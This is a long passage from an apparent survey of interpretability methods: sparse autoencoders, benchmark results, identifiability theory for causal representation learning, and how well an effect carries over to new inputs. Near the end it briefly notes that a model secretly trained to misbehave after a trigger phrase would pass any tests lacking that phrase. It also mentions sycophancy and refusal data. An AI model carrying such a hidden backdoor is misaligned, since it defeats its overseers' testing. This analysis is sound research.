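The most surprising result concerned interpretability. Many latents matched an attribute or a combination of attributes with an F1 score above 0.8. Makelov and colleagues also examined the activations that determine where one of the name-copying heads directs its attention. These activations contain both names, and removing either one changes the log-odds by about 0.5. But with the best settings, SAEs had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5 for 85 per cent of the names in the role of the answer and only 10 per cent of the names in the role of the repeated name.

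The directions for the repeated name are slightly shorter than those for the answer. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the directions for the answer, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name, so the difference in length seems to be at least part of the reason they otherwise learn fewer. The SAEs also split the order of the names, which has only two values, into ten or more latents with no clear meaning. An SAE can therefore miss one factor and easily find another, even when both affect the output equally.

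### A shared benchmark

All of these comparisons used a few tasks that the researchers picked themselves. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Aaron Mueller, Atticus Geiger and others introduced in *MIB* (2025), gives every method the same tasks, models and edited inputs. Using the same edited inputs matters because a different edit can reveal different components, as the experiments with names and noise showed.

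There are four models: GPT-2, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark uses a model on a task only if it gets at least 75 per cent of the answers right. The tasks are:

- completing the sentences about Mary and John,
- adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits,
- answering multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, where the prompt states the colour,
- answering multiple-choice science questions from school exams, in an easy and a hard set,
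- stating the country, continent or language of a city (used only in the track on variables).

Part of the test data is private, so researchers have to upload their results to have them scored.

In the circuit track, a method ranks the connections between a model's components by importance. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked connections, replaces the activations passing through all the others with those from the edited prompt, and calculates

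f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)).

Here m is the log-odds of the original answer against the edited prompt's answer. C stands for the kept connections, ∅ for keeping none and N for the whole network. The benchmark computes f for nine sizes of C, from 0.1 to 50 per cent of the connections, and scores the method by how far f is from 1 across them, so lower scores are better.

For GPT-2 and the sentences about Mary and John, a random ranking scored 0.75, where lower is better. Attribution patching scored 0.03 when it used edited prompts and 0.29 when it used average activations. A method that makes no intervention and only measures how similar one component's output is to another's input scored 0.42. The scoring itself uses edited prompts, which favours methods that use them too, so these results support controlled edits less strongly than they seem to.

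The track on causal variables has more direct evidence about SAEs. Each method chooses part of the activations to represent a variable, and the benchmark copies that part from a source prompt to a base prompt, as in the swaps of light and sight. In the benchmark's causal model for multiple-choice questions, the network first finds the right answer's place in the list and then looks up the letter at that place. Suppose the right answer is fourth in the base prompt, whose options are labelled A to D, and second in the source prompt, where its letter is Q. Copying the place should change the output from D to B, and copying the letter should change it to Q.

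DAS learns new directions for each variable. The other methods learn only which neurons or which SAE latents to copy. These are the percentages of swaps with the predicted result, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets:

| Variable | Model | DAS | Neurons | SAE latents | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the answer, colours | Gemma-2 | 77 (93) | 63 (84) | 51 (65) | 44 (77) |
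| Letter of the answer, colours | Gemma-2 | 95 (97) | 84 (99) | 73 (90) | 61 (100) |
| Place of the answer, easy science | Llama-3.1 | 74 (84) | 69 (82) | 55 (67) | 47 (72) |
| Continent of a city | Gemma-2 | 75 (85) | 66 (71) | 64 (72) | 48 (62) |
| Country of a city | Gemma-2 | 57 (67) | 53 (65) | 49 (56) | 49 (57) |
| Carrying a one in addition | Llama-3.1 | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

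The benchmark has SAE scores for 16 combinations of variable and model. SAE latents had a lower average than DAS in 15 of them and a lower average than ordinary neurons in all 16. The neurons' lead was 6 to 14 points on the multiple-choice questions but only 1 to 4 on the cities. In the best layer, SAE latents sometimes scored slightly higher than neurons, as they did for continents in Gemma-2.

Half of the questions about cities ask about an attribute that the swap shouldn't affect, so a swap that did nothing would score about 50 per cent. The average of 49 for countries means that copying SAE latents was no better than leaving the activations alone, and even DAS was only a little better. For carrying, every method scored at chance in Gemma-2. Nobody knows whether these models carry a one at all, and the two dimensions that Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in Llama-3.1 are a reason not to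 trust a high score on this variable.

### Later results

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that a public competition raised some of the scores. In the circuit track, the best entries combined the rankings of several methods or discarded connections whose effects changed sign from one sample to another. In the track on variables, one team extended DAS with non-linear functions. The simpler version of this extension, a rotation followed by a function that squashes large values, raised the average in Llama-3.1 from 75 to 84 for continents, from 58 to 70 for countries and from 63 to 72 for languages. It did not improve the score for carrying (53, compared with 54 for DAS).

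Arad and colleagues warn that the problem with flexible maps may explain these gains. But the simpler version did about as well as one with an extra neural network, so the gains don't seem to require much flexibility.

Work from 2026 suggests that SAEs' low scores come partly from their design, and not just from the lack of labels. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, divide the space of activations into as many as 32,000 regions, each with a centre and ten directions of its own. They describe an activation by the region it falls in and its position there:

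a ≈ μₖ + Wₖz,

where μₖ is the centre of region k, the columns of Wₖ are its directions, and z contains the distances along them. Like an SAE, this method learns from unlabelled text. On tasks from the benchmark, it did better than SAEs, beat a learned choice of neurons in five of eight cases, and was often competitive with DAS.

SAEs have improved too. In *Shaped SAEs*, Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow (2026) adjust the activations before decomposing them. Probes limited to a few features did better on one benchmark with features from their SAE than with those from earlier SAEs or the original neurons, but the gains on another benchmark were marginal. However, they say that methods trained with labels do better than SAEs at detecting concepts, steering a model's output and locating causal variables.

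### Finding factors that nobody thought to vary

All these tests begin with a concept that someone has already named. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that this is why SAEs do so badly. They consider SAEs poor for acting on known concepts but powerful for discovering unknown ones.

They sort the published results by whether researchers chose the concept in advance or were trying to discover it. In one negative study, researchers trained probes on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players, and found that SAE latents provided no benefit beyond the original activations. In another, with 500 concepts, asking a language model whether a text contained a concept worked better than using an SAE. Asking the model to include a concept in its answer also worked better than increasing the matching latent.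 In the positive studies, researchers were looking for unknown concepts, such as what makes people click on news headlines, or what a language model represents after it writes the first line of a poem.

Peng and colleagues suggest that SAEs do worse at detection because the rebuilt activation contains less information than the original. That can't be the full explanation, because a less complete description can still be easier to learn from, as Noroozi and colleagues show for probes limited to a few features. The explanation for steering is more convincing, since developers train language models to follow instructions and including a topic is an easy one.

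The distinction reflects a real weakness of controlled edits. Someone who deletes lamps and dogs will not learn that the network also responds to the word "cellar" if that word is in every version. Rane and colleagues had a similar problem with brain scans, because they could not name what their labelled concepts left unexplained. An SAE at least produces a list of candidates for what the network might be responding to.

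I think the evidence that SAEs help discover unknown concepts is weaker than the evidence against using them on known ones, though. The study of headlines trained its SAE on numerical summaries of the texts and looked for latents that predicted clicks. Those latents can reveal something about headlines and readers, but they don't show what any network uses to make a decision. Language models can also propose factors to test, as they did for Arcuschin and colleagues. But an SAE's candidates come from the network's activations, so it might suggest a factor that no reader would notice in the text.

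The list of candidates is also incomplete. In the name-copying head, SAEs missed 90 per cent of the repeated names. Latents can therefore suggest factors to investigate, but a missing latent is weak evidence that a factor doesn't matter.

### Training and testing on the same factor

Defenders of SAEs can also object that the benchmarks are unfair. DAS learns its directions from swaps of the same variable the benchmark scores it on, whereas the SAEs learned theirs from general text, with no information about that variable. *MIB* treats DAS as an upper standard for methods that learn features without labels, and says DAS's lead is unsurprising.

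The objection is right about DAS, but it doesn't explain why SAE latents did worse than neurons. The benchmark used the same labelled examples to choose both neurons and latents, and nobody trained the neurons to represent single concepts. This is the fairest comparison in the benchmark, because an SAE is supposed to provide better units than neurons.

DAS also doesn't need much labelled data. The colour questions had only 110 training examples, and DAS still averaged 77 per cent on the position of the answer in Gemma-2, compared with 51 per cent for SAE latents. But DAS has to learn new directions for every variable, and someone has to write the causal model and the pairs of prompts. Once an SAE exists, anyone can search its latents for any concept, which saves a lot of work for a researcher with many vague hypotheses.

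Training on a factor also affects what a high score means, because it can lead DAS to parasite features. SAEs are trained without the outputs that a swap should produce, so a latent that works is less likely to be an artifact of the search. This advantage shrinks when researchers pick the best latents out of tens of thousands by their effect on the output.

### Using an SAE to propose factors and edits to test them

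The two approaches are good at different stages of an investigation, so it makes sense to combine them. For the question of whether someone could read in the cellar, the procedure could be:

1. Run the network on many varied scenes. For each SAE latent, set it to zero and measure the change in the log-odds of "yes". Keep the latents with the largest effects.
2. Read passages on which each of these latents is strongly active, weakly active and inactive. Describe the difference as a fact about the scene that an editor could change.
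3. Write new scenes and change that fact in several different wordings, along with sham edits. Measure the total effect.
4. Check whether the latent changed too. If it did, copy its value from one run to the other to see how much of the effect it carries.
5. Use the pairs to calculate a direction for the factor, as Makelov and colleagues did, and test it on forms of the factor that were not in the pairs.

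Suppose a latent is active on candles, torches and campfires, and a language model labels it "fire". The experimenter can replace a candle with an electric lamp or an unlit candle. If the latent stays active with the lamp but not with the unlit candle, light is the factor that matters, and "fire" was too narrow. Someone who read only the passages with the strongest activation could easily have missed this.

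The experimenter needs new scenes in step 3 because the largest effects among thousands of latents will include some that are large by luck. The possible results of an edit are:

| | The latent changes | The latent doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| **The output changes** | The factor matters, and the latent may carry some of its effect | The factor matters, but its effect takes another route, as with "short" |
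| **The output doesn't change** | The activations reflect the factor, but the answer doesn't depend on it in this scene | The label is probably wrong, or too broad |

An unchanged output is weak evidence if the scene has a second source of light.

Edits can correct a bad label, but they can't recover a factor that no latent suggested. A language model that reads the same scenes could propose more candidates for step 3, and the direction calculated in step 5 may detect cases where the latent was inactive.

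## When unlabelled factors can be recovered

An SAE may suggest a factor that nobody thought to vary, but another dictionary could fit the same activations equally well and suggest a different one. Causal representation learning (CRL) is the study of when data are consistent with only one set of factors. It starts from the equation x = g(z), as in the cellar example, but here both g and z are unknown. Suppose someone has thousands of photographs of cellars, with no labels and no access to whatever produced them. The goal is an encoder r that turns each photograph into a list of numbers, one for the brightness of the lamp, one for the position of the dog, and so on.

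The photographs don't determine whether brightness comes first or second in the list of factors, or what units to measure it in, but this ambiguity is harmless. If they determine everything else about the factors, the factors are identifiable "up to permutation and scaling".

### Why a good reconstruction isn't enough

An autoencoder consists of an encoder r and a decoder q that tries to rebuild the photograph from the encoder's numbers. Training minimises the average of ‖x − q(r(x))‖². Now take any reversible function m, apply it after the encoder, and undo it before the decoder. The rebuilt photograph is

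q(m⁻¹(m(r(x)))) = q(r(x)),

so the error is exactly the same, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out. But the numbers in the middle are now m(r(x)), which may mix the lamp with the dog.

Knowing how the factors vary doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose brightness z₁ and position z₂ are independent and both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

u₁ = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂ and u₂ = −0.8z₁ + 0.6z₂.

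The variables u₁ and u₂ are also independent, with the same normal distribution, and they contain the same information as z. Someone who sees only photographs has no reason to prefer z to u, even though brightening the lamp changes both u₁ and u₂.

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) proved that this problem arises for any two or more independent factors z with a probability density. There are infinitely many reversible functions m such that m(z) has the same distribution as z, but every entry of m(z) depends on every entry of z. One such function converts each factor to a normally distributed one, rotates the results as above, and converts back. More photographs don't help to choose between z and m(z), because both predict exactly the same photographs.

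The theorem rules out a method that works for every g, but a method may still work if g has a helpful structure. For example, if g is linear, the factors can't be converted to normal ones and back, and a rotation that mixes independent factors makes them dependent unless they are normal. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that training may happen to favour the right solution, though this is hard to rely on.

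SAEs assume that few concepts are active at once, which also narrows the possibilities. The classical guarantees for this kind of dictionary require its directions to be nearly at right angles. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), this is probably impossible in language models, because their features are correlated, and identifiability "remains a stubborn issue in SAEs". One remedy the review describes is to retrain the language model together with its SAE while forcing the directions apart. This makes the features easier to recover, but they are features of the retrained model rather than the original.

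### What pairs of scenes add

Suppose the photographs come in pairs, taken before and after the dog moved. Only z₂ changes in the right description, while both u₁ and u₂ change in the rotated one. A learner that selects the description with the fewest changes will therefore select the right one, even without labels for what moved.

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this in 2020 for pairs that share some factors, assuming the factors are independent. In 2022, Johann Brehmer and colleagues allowed the factors to cause one another and used pairs from before and after an intervention. *Weakly Supervised Representation Learning with Sparse Perturbations* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2022) dropped most assumptions about how the factors vary. It compared the scene just before and just after a change, leaving out later consequences, such as a ball falling after someone pushes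 it to the edge of a table.

Their simplest theorem makes these assumptions about a scene with d factors:

- The factors vary continuously and can take any values.
- The function g is smooth (in the strict sense that a power series describes it around every point), and different factors always produce different pictures.
- Each scene comes with d altered versions. In version k the factors are z + δₖ, and the unknown changes δ₁, …, δ_d are the same for every scene.
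- Each change affects exactly one factor, and together the changes cover all the factors.
- The combined function h(z) = r(g(z)) meets a further regularity condition.

The learner looks for an encoder r and guesses δ′₁, …, δ′_d such that

r(xₖ) = r(x) + δ′ₖ

for every scene x and altered version xₖ. Each guess must have one non-zero entry, and together the guesses must cover all the entries. The theorem states that any encoder that succeeds recovers the factors up to permutation and scaling, plus a constant. The proof has four steps:

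1. Replace r(g(z)) with h(z). The learner's equation becomes h(z + δₖ) = h(z) + δ′ₖ for every z.
2. Differentiate both sides. The slopes of h must be the same at z + δₖ as at z. With the regularity condition, this means that they never change in the direction of δₖ.
3. The d changes point in d independent directions, so the slopes never change in any direction. Therefore h(z) = Az + c for some matrix A and constant c.
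4. Put this back into the equation from step 1, which gives Aδₖ = δ′ₖ. Both δₖ and δ′ₖ have a single non-zero entry, so each column of A has a single non-zero entry too. Since the guesses cover all the entries, no two columns share a row. A therefore only reorders and rescales the factors.

The regularity condition excludes, by assumption, encoders that mix factors in a regular pattern that the learner's test misses. Suppose the dog always moves by exactly one metre, and one of the encoder's numbers is the lamp's brightness plus 0.1 × sin(2π × the dog's position in metres). The sine wave repeats every metre, so this number stays the same whenever the dog moves, and the encoder passes the test even though it has mixed the two factors. In practice, moving the dog by many different distances would reveal the mixing.

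If every change affects a block of factors, such as the horizontal and vertical positions of a ball, the learner can separate one ball from another but not the two coordinates of each ball. It can separate the coordinates too if the blocks overlap. For example, moving a single ball diagonally shows which numbers belong to that ball, and moving two balls sideways shows which numbers are horizontal positions. A number in both groups must be the first ball's horizontal position.

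Ahuja and colleagues tested this on computer-drawn pictures of two to four balls. They scored the results with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each recovered number with one true factor and averages the strength of the correlations, so a perfect score is 1. The MCC was 0.98 to 0.99 when each change moved one ball along one axis. When each change affected two coordinates, it was 0.71 to 0.87 with one block per factor and 0.86 to 0.93 when the blocks included every pair of coordinates.

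### When sentiment and topic change together

For a language model, the data are activations instead of photographs. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of texts in which sentiment and topic always change together. Suppose sentiment has a direction d_s in the activations and topic has a direction d_t. Every pair of texts consists of a film review and a restaurant review with a different verdict. The difference between their activations is

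Δs d_s + Δt d_t,

where neither Δs nor Δt is ever zero.

If the film review is always equally favourable and the restaurant review always equally unfavourable, every difference is a multiple of one direction. A learner biased towards few changes will find a single factor, "favourable film review". Adding its direction to an activation would change both the verdict and the subject.

If Δs and Δt vary independently, the differences fill the plane that contains d_s and d_t, so the learner can find the plane. But for almost any pair of axes in that plane, almost every difference has two non-zero coordinates, so counting non-zero coordinates doesn't help the learner choose a pair.

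Adding pairs in which only the topic changes determines the topic direction, because an axis along d_t describes each of these pairs with one number instead of two. The other axis can still point almost anywhere in the plane, so the sentiment direction remains unknown. To find it, the learner also needs pairs in which the sentiment changes but the topic does not.

These pairs don't have to isolate sentiment. Suppose length can change too, and every pair of texts differs in two of the three factors (sentiment, topic and length), with all three combinations represented. The sentiment–topic plane and the sentiment–length plane then share only one direction, which is d_s. Changing exactly one factor of a text is difficult, and it matters less than ensuring that no two factors always change together.

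### Learning from differences between texts

*Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to pairs of texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase involves five concepts, three of which change. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) takes as input the difference δ between the two texts' last-layer activations at the last token. It doesn't need labels for which concepts changed.

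Training minimises the average of ‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² while keeping the average number of non-zero entries in r(δ) below a limit β. In practice, the method limits the total size of the entries instead. An SSAE is thus trained to represent each pair using few changed concepts, rather than each text using few active concepts as in an ordinary SAE.

The method is guaranteed to recover the changing concepts, up to permutation and scaling, if the activations represent concepts linearly and β equals the true average number of changes. For every concept, the pairs that leave it unchanged must also together change all the others, as in the example with length. Under these conditions, a perfect reconstruction can differ from the right answer only by a linear mixture, and any mixing beyond permutation and scaling raises the average number of non-zero entries above β. Adding any one column of the decoder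 to an activation therefore changes one concept.

They tested SSAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M, with several kinds of text. These are some of the MCC scores for Gemma:

| Texts | SSAE | SAE from Gemma Scope | Probe trained with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in English and French | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Words with two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| True and false answers | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
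| Sycophantic and other answers | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusals and other answers | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies with gender and profession | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The correlated concepts are the most interesting case, because in theory an SSAE can separate them as long as they don't always change together. On refusals and biographies, the SSAE's advantage over the SAE is smaller than the variation between training runs.

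MCC can be high even when a method has not separated the factors. Suppose two true factors have a correlation of 0.9, and a method copies the first into both of its outputs. The correlations are 1 and 0.9, so the MCC is 0.95. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) reports false positives of up to 0.97 from correlation between factors. Such correlation can't easily explain the gap between 0.90 and 0.58, since both methods were tested on the same words, but it makes the 0.90 hard to interpret by itself.

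Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues also learned a direction from English to French using words for occupations, and applied it to words for household objects. The SSAE's direction transferred well, but the SAEs' directions did no better than simple baselines. When they gave the SSAE more outputs than there were changing concepts, the MCC fell substantially, but the directions became better at changing the activations as intended. This result weakens their argument that accurate steering depends on identifiability.

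The assumption most likely to fail on ordinary text is that the number of concepts that change across the pairs is no larger than the number of dimensions in an activation (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B). Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues suggest that users can pair random texts, but random texts differ in a vast number of ways, and people usually train SAEs because a network seems to represent more concepts than it has dimensions. The proof also assumes that the size of each change varies continuously, but a text usually switches from English to French all at once.

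### Learning from differences in behaviour

Even if an SSAE recovers every concept that changes, many of those concepts may not affect the answer a researcher wants to explain. In 2020, Matthew O'Shaughnessy and colleagues addressed this problem for image classifiers in their work on generative causal explanations. They trained a model to generate images from two groups of hidden factors, and rewarded it when changing one group had a large effect on the classifier's output. The other group accounted for the remaining variation in the images.

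*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) also uses the output to find factors, but it supports its method with a theorem. Suppose a language model predicts from a short biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. It usually outputs yes for lawyers and no for painters, but for accountants it outputs yes more often for men than for women. The model's behaviour then falls into four classes: high-paid occupations, medium-paid men, medium-paid women and low-paid occupations.

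The method's input is the activations for many biographies and the class of each answer. It doesn't use labels for gender or occupation. An encoder reduces the activations to a few numbers ẑ, and training has two objectives:

- Predict the class c from ẑ, using probabilities proportional to exp(w_c·ẑ), where w_c is a learned list of weights.
- For each pair of classes, find an example from each such that their ẑ's differ in only one entry.

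Going from a medium-paid woman to a medium-paid man changes only gender, and going from a medium-paid woman to a high-paid woman changes only occupation. These single-factor changes therefore favour an encoder that gives each factor its own number. The method is again guaranteed to recover the factors up to permutation and scaling, and the proof adapts the one by Ahuja and colleagues. The method doesn't need matched pairs, because it searches the data for examples that could serve as pairs.

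The main test used real biographies and activations from three language models, but Goyal and colleagues simulated the answers so that they depended on gender and occupation exactly as the theory requires. For Llama-3.1-8B, the MCC was 0.81 with both objectives and 0.54 with prediction alone. Two SAE latents chosen to predict the simulated behaviour scored 0.51. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is unequal, because the SAE was not trained to predict the behaviour. But even when they used the labels to pick the best latent for each factor, the SAE's best score on a related measure of separation was 0.76, against 0.86 for their method.

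Goyal and colleagues then studied real refusals by Llama-3.1-8B, sorting its responses into three groups by the probability of refusing. Harmful, harmless and seemingly harmful prompts formed clusters that lined up with the two axes of ẑ, which the team interprets as harmfulness and topic. There were no true factors to compare the axes with, so this interpretation is a hypothesis to test with new prompts, and the result does not confirm the theorem a second time.

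The assumption most likely to fail is that each factor alone separates some pair of behaviour classes. For example, whether Ann can read in the cellar depends on both light and her glasses. If the only classes are "yes" and "no", adding a lamp changes "no" to "yes" in some scenes, and adding the glasses does so in others. Neither factor alone accounts for the difference between the classes, so the theorem doesn't apply, even though the rule is simple. Dividing the answers more finely by probability may help, but only if the model's confidence varies across these scenes.

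### Learning from the order of words

A text also provides variation without any pairing, because its factors change from one token to the next. Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, use this to look for factors and the relations between them. The input is a series of activations x₁, x₂, … from one layer. They assume that each activation is a linear mixture of the factors at that token, and that the factors follow

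zₜ = B₁zₜ₋₁ + B₂zₜ₋₂ + … + Mzₜ + εₜ.

The matrices B₁, B₂, … contain the influences of factors at earlier tokens. M contains the influences between factors at the same token, which cannot form loops, and εₜ is independent noise. In legal texts, for instance, a factor for "appeals" might raise a later factor for "affirmed".

The training objective has three parts: the squared error of the rebuilt activations, the average size of the noise, and the total size of the entries in B and M. The last part removes unnecessary influences.

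The method is guaranteed to recover the factors, up to permutation and scaling, if they vary enough in response to earlier ones and the network of influences is sparse in a particular way. When two factors are linked, one of them must not also be linked to all of the other's remaining neighbours. If linked factors also have different influences from earlier tokens, the method can recover the network of influences too.

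Song and colleagues chose a linear model largely because other methods are too slow. In their tests on artificial data, one earlier method ran out of memory above 200 factors and another failed beyond 16. The linear model reached an MCC of about 0.9 with up to 1,024 factors, but the data came from the same kind of linear process that it assumes.

They also trained the model on Pythia-160M's activations for 50 million tokens, allowing influences from up to 20 tokens back. To check the relations it found, they chose texts with an obvious pattern and measured how many standard deviations the relevant coefficient stood out by. The scores were 20 for legal texts, 9 for XML code and 3 for emails, compared with less than 1 for an SAE followed by ordinary regression. The model also found a relation from adjectives of nationality to the nouns that follow them.

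These relations describe which activations tend to follow which. "Affirmed" often follows "appeals" in court documents, so the same pattern could appear if a third factor, such as a legal style, produced both. Song and colleagues didn't change the factor for "appeals" to see whether the factor for "affirmed" changed.

The assumption most likely to fail on text is that the influences in B are fixed. Which earlier words an attention head uses depends on the text. In the cellar scene, the activation at "newspaper" may depend strongly on "lamp" in one version and hardly at all in another, though the words are the same distance apart in both. The theorem also covers at most as many factors as the activations have dimensions, but most of the examples from Pythia used 3,072 factors for 768 dimensions.

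### Three methods in a light tunnel

Researchers usually test CRL methods on artificial data that satisfy the methods' own assumptions. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, instead used a real box with a lamp in it. The lamp's red, green and blue levels are adjustable, and its light passes through two rotating polarising filters to a camera. The experimenters set all five hidden factors, which are the three colour levels and the two filter angles, so they know the true values for every photograph.

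They tested one method from each of three families. For the method that learns from interventions, they took 10,000 photographs under normal settings and, for each factor, another 10,000 with its average value shifted. They also built a simulator that produced nearly identical pictures without the noise of a real lamp and camera. The method's MCC was 0.89 on the simulated pictures but 0.29 on the real photographs. It also returned very different causal relations each time they restarted training. Since the two sets of pictures differed mainly in noise, the method probably failed because it assumes a noiseless g.

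The next method compares different measurements of the same scene to find the factors they share. It recovered the colours from the photographs and the light sensors, but it could not recover a filter's angle from the photographs and an angle sensor, even though the sensor's reading is almost exactly the angle. The overall brightness of a photograph depends on the difference between the two filters' angles, so the separate angles show up mainly in reflections around the edge. The photographs do contain the angles, because a network with the same design could recover them when trained on the correct angles.

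The last method, CITRIS, learns from sequences of pictures and a record of which factor someone changed at each step. Its recovered numbers predicted the matching factors with an average R² (where 1 is perfect) of only 0.09 on real pictures and 0.12 on simulated ones. Noise can't be the main problem here, and Gamella and colleagues couldn't find out why the method failed.

The experiment fairly tests whether these methods work outside their usual examples, and mostly they did not. Gamella and colleagues reproduced the methods' original experiments, tried many training configurations and consulted the inventors of two of the methods. They can't rule out that another network design or more data would have helped. They also caution that the experiment tests assumptions about g, not about how factors cause one another in the world, because they themselves chose the causal relations between the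 settings.

This test did not include the methods for language models, and a light tunnel has little in common with a language model's activations. But the failures are a reason for caution about results such as those from Pythia or the refusals, where nobody knows the true factors and a wrong answer could easily go unnoticed.

### How much identification a claim needs

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers should state which conclusions their evidence can separate, and that what anyone can identify depends on the variation available. They compare this to two pieces of iron, one magnetised, which can be told apart with a magnet but not by looking at them or weighing them. Similarly, if sentiment and topic change together in every pair of reviews, a thousand pairs are no better than ten for separating the two.

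One study annotated 186 claims from 50 papers to see how well researchers match their claims to their evidence. It placed both the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's three levels. About half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supports. In a typical case, researchers run a patching experiment and then state that a component "encodes" a concept or that they have found "the" circuit for a behaviour.

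This figure depends on how literally one reads the wording. The annotators assigned levels according to verbs, and many researchers use "encodes" to make a modest claim. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues call the study a pilot and attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings. The figure is therefore better evidence that readers may misunderstand claims than that the claims are wrong.

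Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging interpretability by its success on well-chosen practical tasks, without requiring proof that it has found the true factors. Methods that lack this proof have already had some success. For example, adding a direction to a model's activations can make it refuse requests, and probes can predict whether a statement is true.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues reply that success on one task is useful only if it carries over to others, and often it doesn't. Edits to a model's knowledge can fail when someone paraphrases the question, and probes can fail on new kinds of text. They argue that with a theorem, researchers would at least know which assumption to check and what failure to expect.

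The reply makes a good case for testing methods on new inputs, but a weaker one for requiring theorems. A guarantee holds for new texts only if its assumptions hold for them too, and the light tunnel shows that a method can fail for reasons its inventors did not anticipate. The theory is still useful before an experiment starts. Someone who knows that sentiment and topic changed together in every pair can predict that the learned direction will affect both, and can collect better pairs.

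The two sides are closer than they may seem, because Joshi, Mueller and colleagues accept that many tasks don't require fully separate factors. A linear classifier works equally well if the factors are linearly mixed, since it can undo the mixture. Steering a model towards politeness may require isolating only a block of related concepts. But changing a single fact in a model's knowledge requires a separate direction for that fact.

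## Which inputs an interpretation should cover

Suppose a factor raises the probability of an answer by 0.30 on short prompts and by 0.02 on long ones (invented figures). If a tenth of the prompts are short, the average effect is

0.1 × 0.30 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.048,

and if nine tenths are short, it is

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.272.

A factor's average effect depends on both the network and the inputs used to calculate it. Two researchers studying the same network with different inputs could correctly reach different conclusions, one that the factor hardly matters and the other that it matters a great deal.

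*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this explicit by defining the thing to be explained as a pair (f, P), where f is the network and P is the distribution of its inputs. In its proposed framework, researchers also state which causal questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure error. Once these choices are fixed, finding the best explanation is an objective problem. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and got a statistically significant response because they had not corrected for testing many places at once.

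The paper also says that its framework is not meant for systems without a fixed distribution of inputs. A general chatbot is arguably such a system, because people use it for recipes, legal questions and code in proportions that keep changing. This is the difficulty tailcalled raised on LessWrong.

### Carrying an effect to new inputs

In the example, reporting the two effects separately is more useful than reporting either average, because anyone can then calculate the average for their own prompts. Let TE₁, TE₂, … be the effects on different types of prompt, and w₁, w₂, … the shares of those types in the new setting. The new average is

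w₁TE₁ + w₂TE₂ + …

If 40 per cent of the new prompts are short, this gives 0.132.

Experiments that change activations support claims about the average change over the prompts tested, as Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out. In causal inference, the theory of transportability describes when such a result also holds in another setting. The formula above requires that the researcher has tested every type of prompt that occurs in the new setting, and that the effect within each type is the same in both settings.

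The second condition fails easily. For example, "long" may have meant two pages in the experiment but a hundred in the new setting. In the hiring study, just adding a realistic company description widened one model's racial gap.

One check is to measure the effect again on a few hundred prompts from the new setting. If the effect on the long prompts is now 0.10 instead of 0.02, the average is 0.18 rather than 0.132, and "long" was too broad a type.

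### One extra input

Such checks can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a forum post, describes a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal. The output depends only on x₁. The post argues that a simpler causal model in which x₂ produces the output is still a valid causal abstraction of this network, because the definition requires only that each intervention on the simpler model has some matching intervention on the network. But the simpler model makes wrong predictions when x₁ and x₂ differ.

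In this case the experimenter can simply set the two inputs to different values. But a commenter sketched a proof that the problem is much more general:

1. Take any n inputs on which a simple causal model is a valid abstraction of a network, and number them from 1 to n.
2. Build a second network that receives each input together with its number. It ignores the number if it is n or less, and adds 1 to its output if the number is larger.
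3. The simple model is as valid for the second network as it was for the first, provided that the inputs are the n numbered ones.
4. Now add one input, the first one again but with the number n + 1. The output is 1 higher than the simple model predicts.

The post's author agreed, offered a similar construction and called it unsurprising. Ruling out such networks requires further assumptions, and the author thought researchers should work harder to find suitable assumptions. Another commenter suggested attaching a condition to each explanation, such as "x₁ = x₂". The author replied that this would make the predictions correct, but the explanation still wouldn't describe the mechanism well.

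For someone who only needs predictions, a stated condition is enough, but it is hard to know which condition to state. A model that someone has secretly trained to misbehave after a particular phrase works in much the same way as the commenter's network, so that network is less contrived than it may look. Any number of tests without the phrase would miss the misbehavior. Assuming that a network has no such special case is reasonable when nobody had a motive to plant one.

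### A neuron with three meanings

A real network can give different results on different texts even if nobody has planted an exception in it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described a historical event. Those from novels described somebody pulling a document or a walkie-talkie out of a briefcase or a coat.

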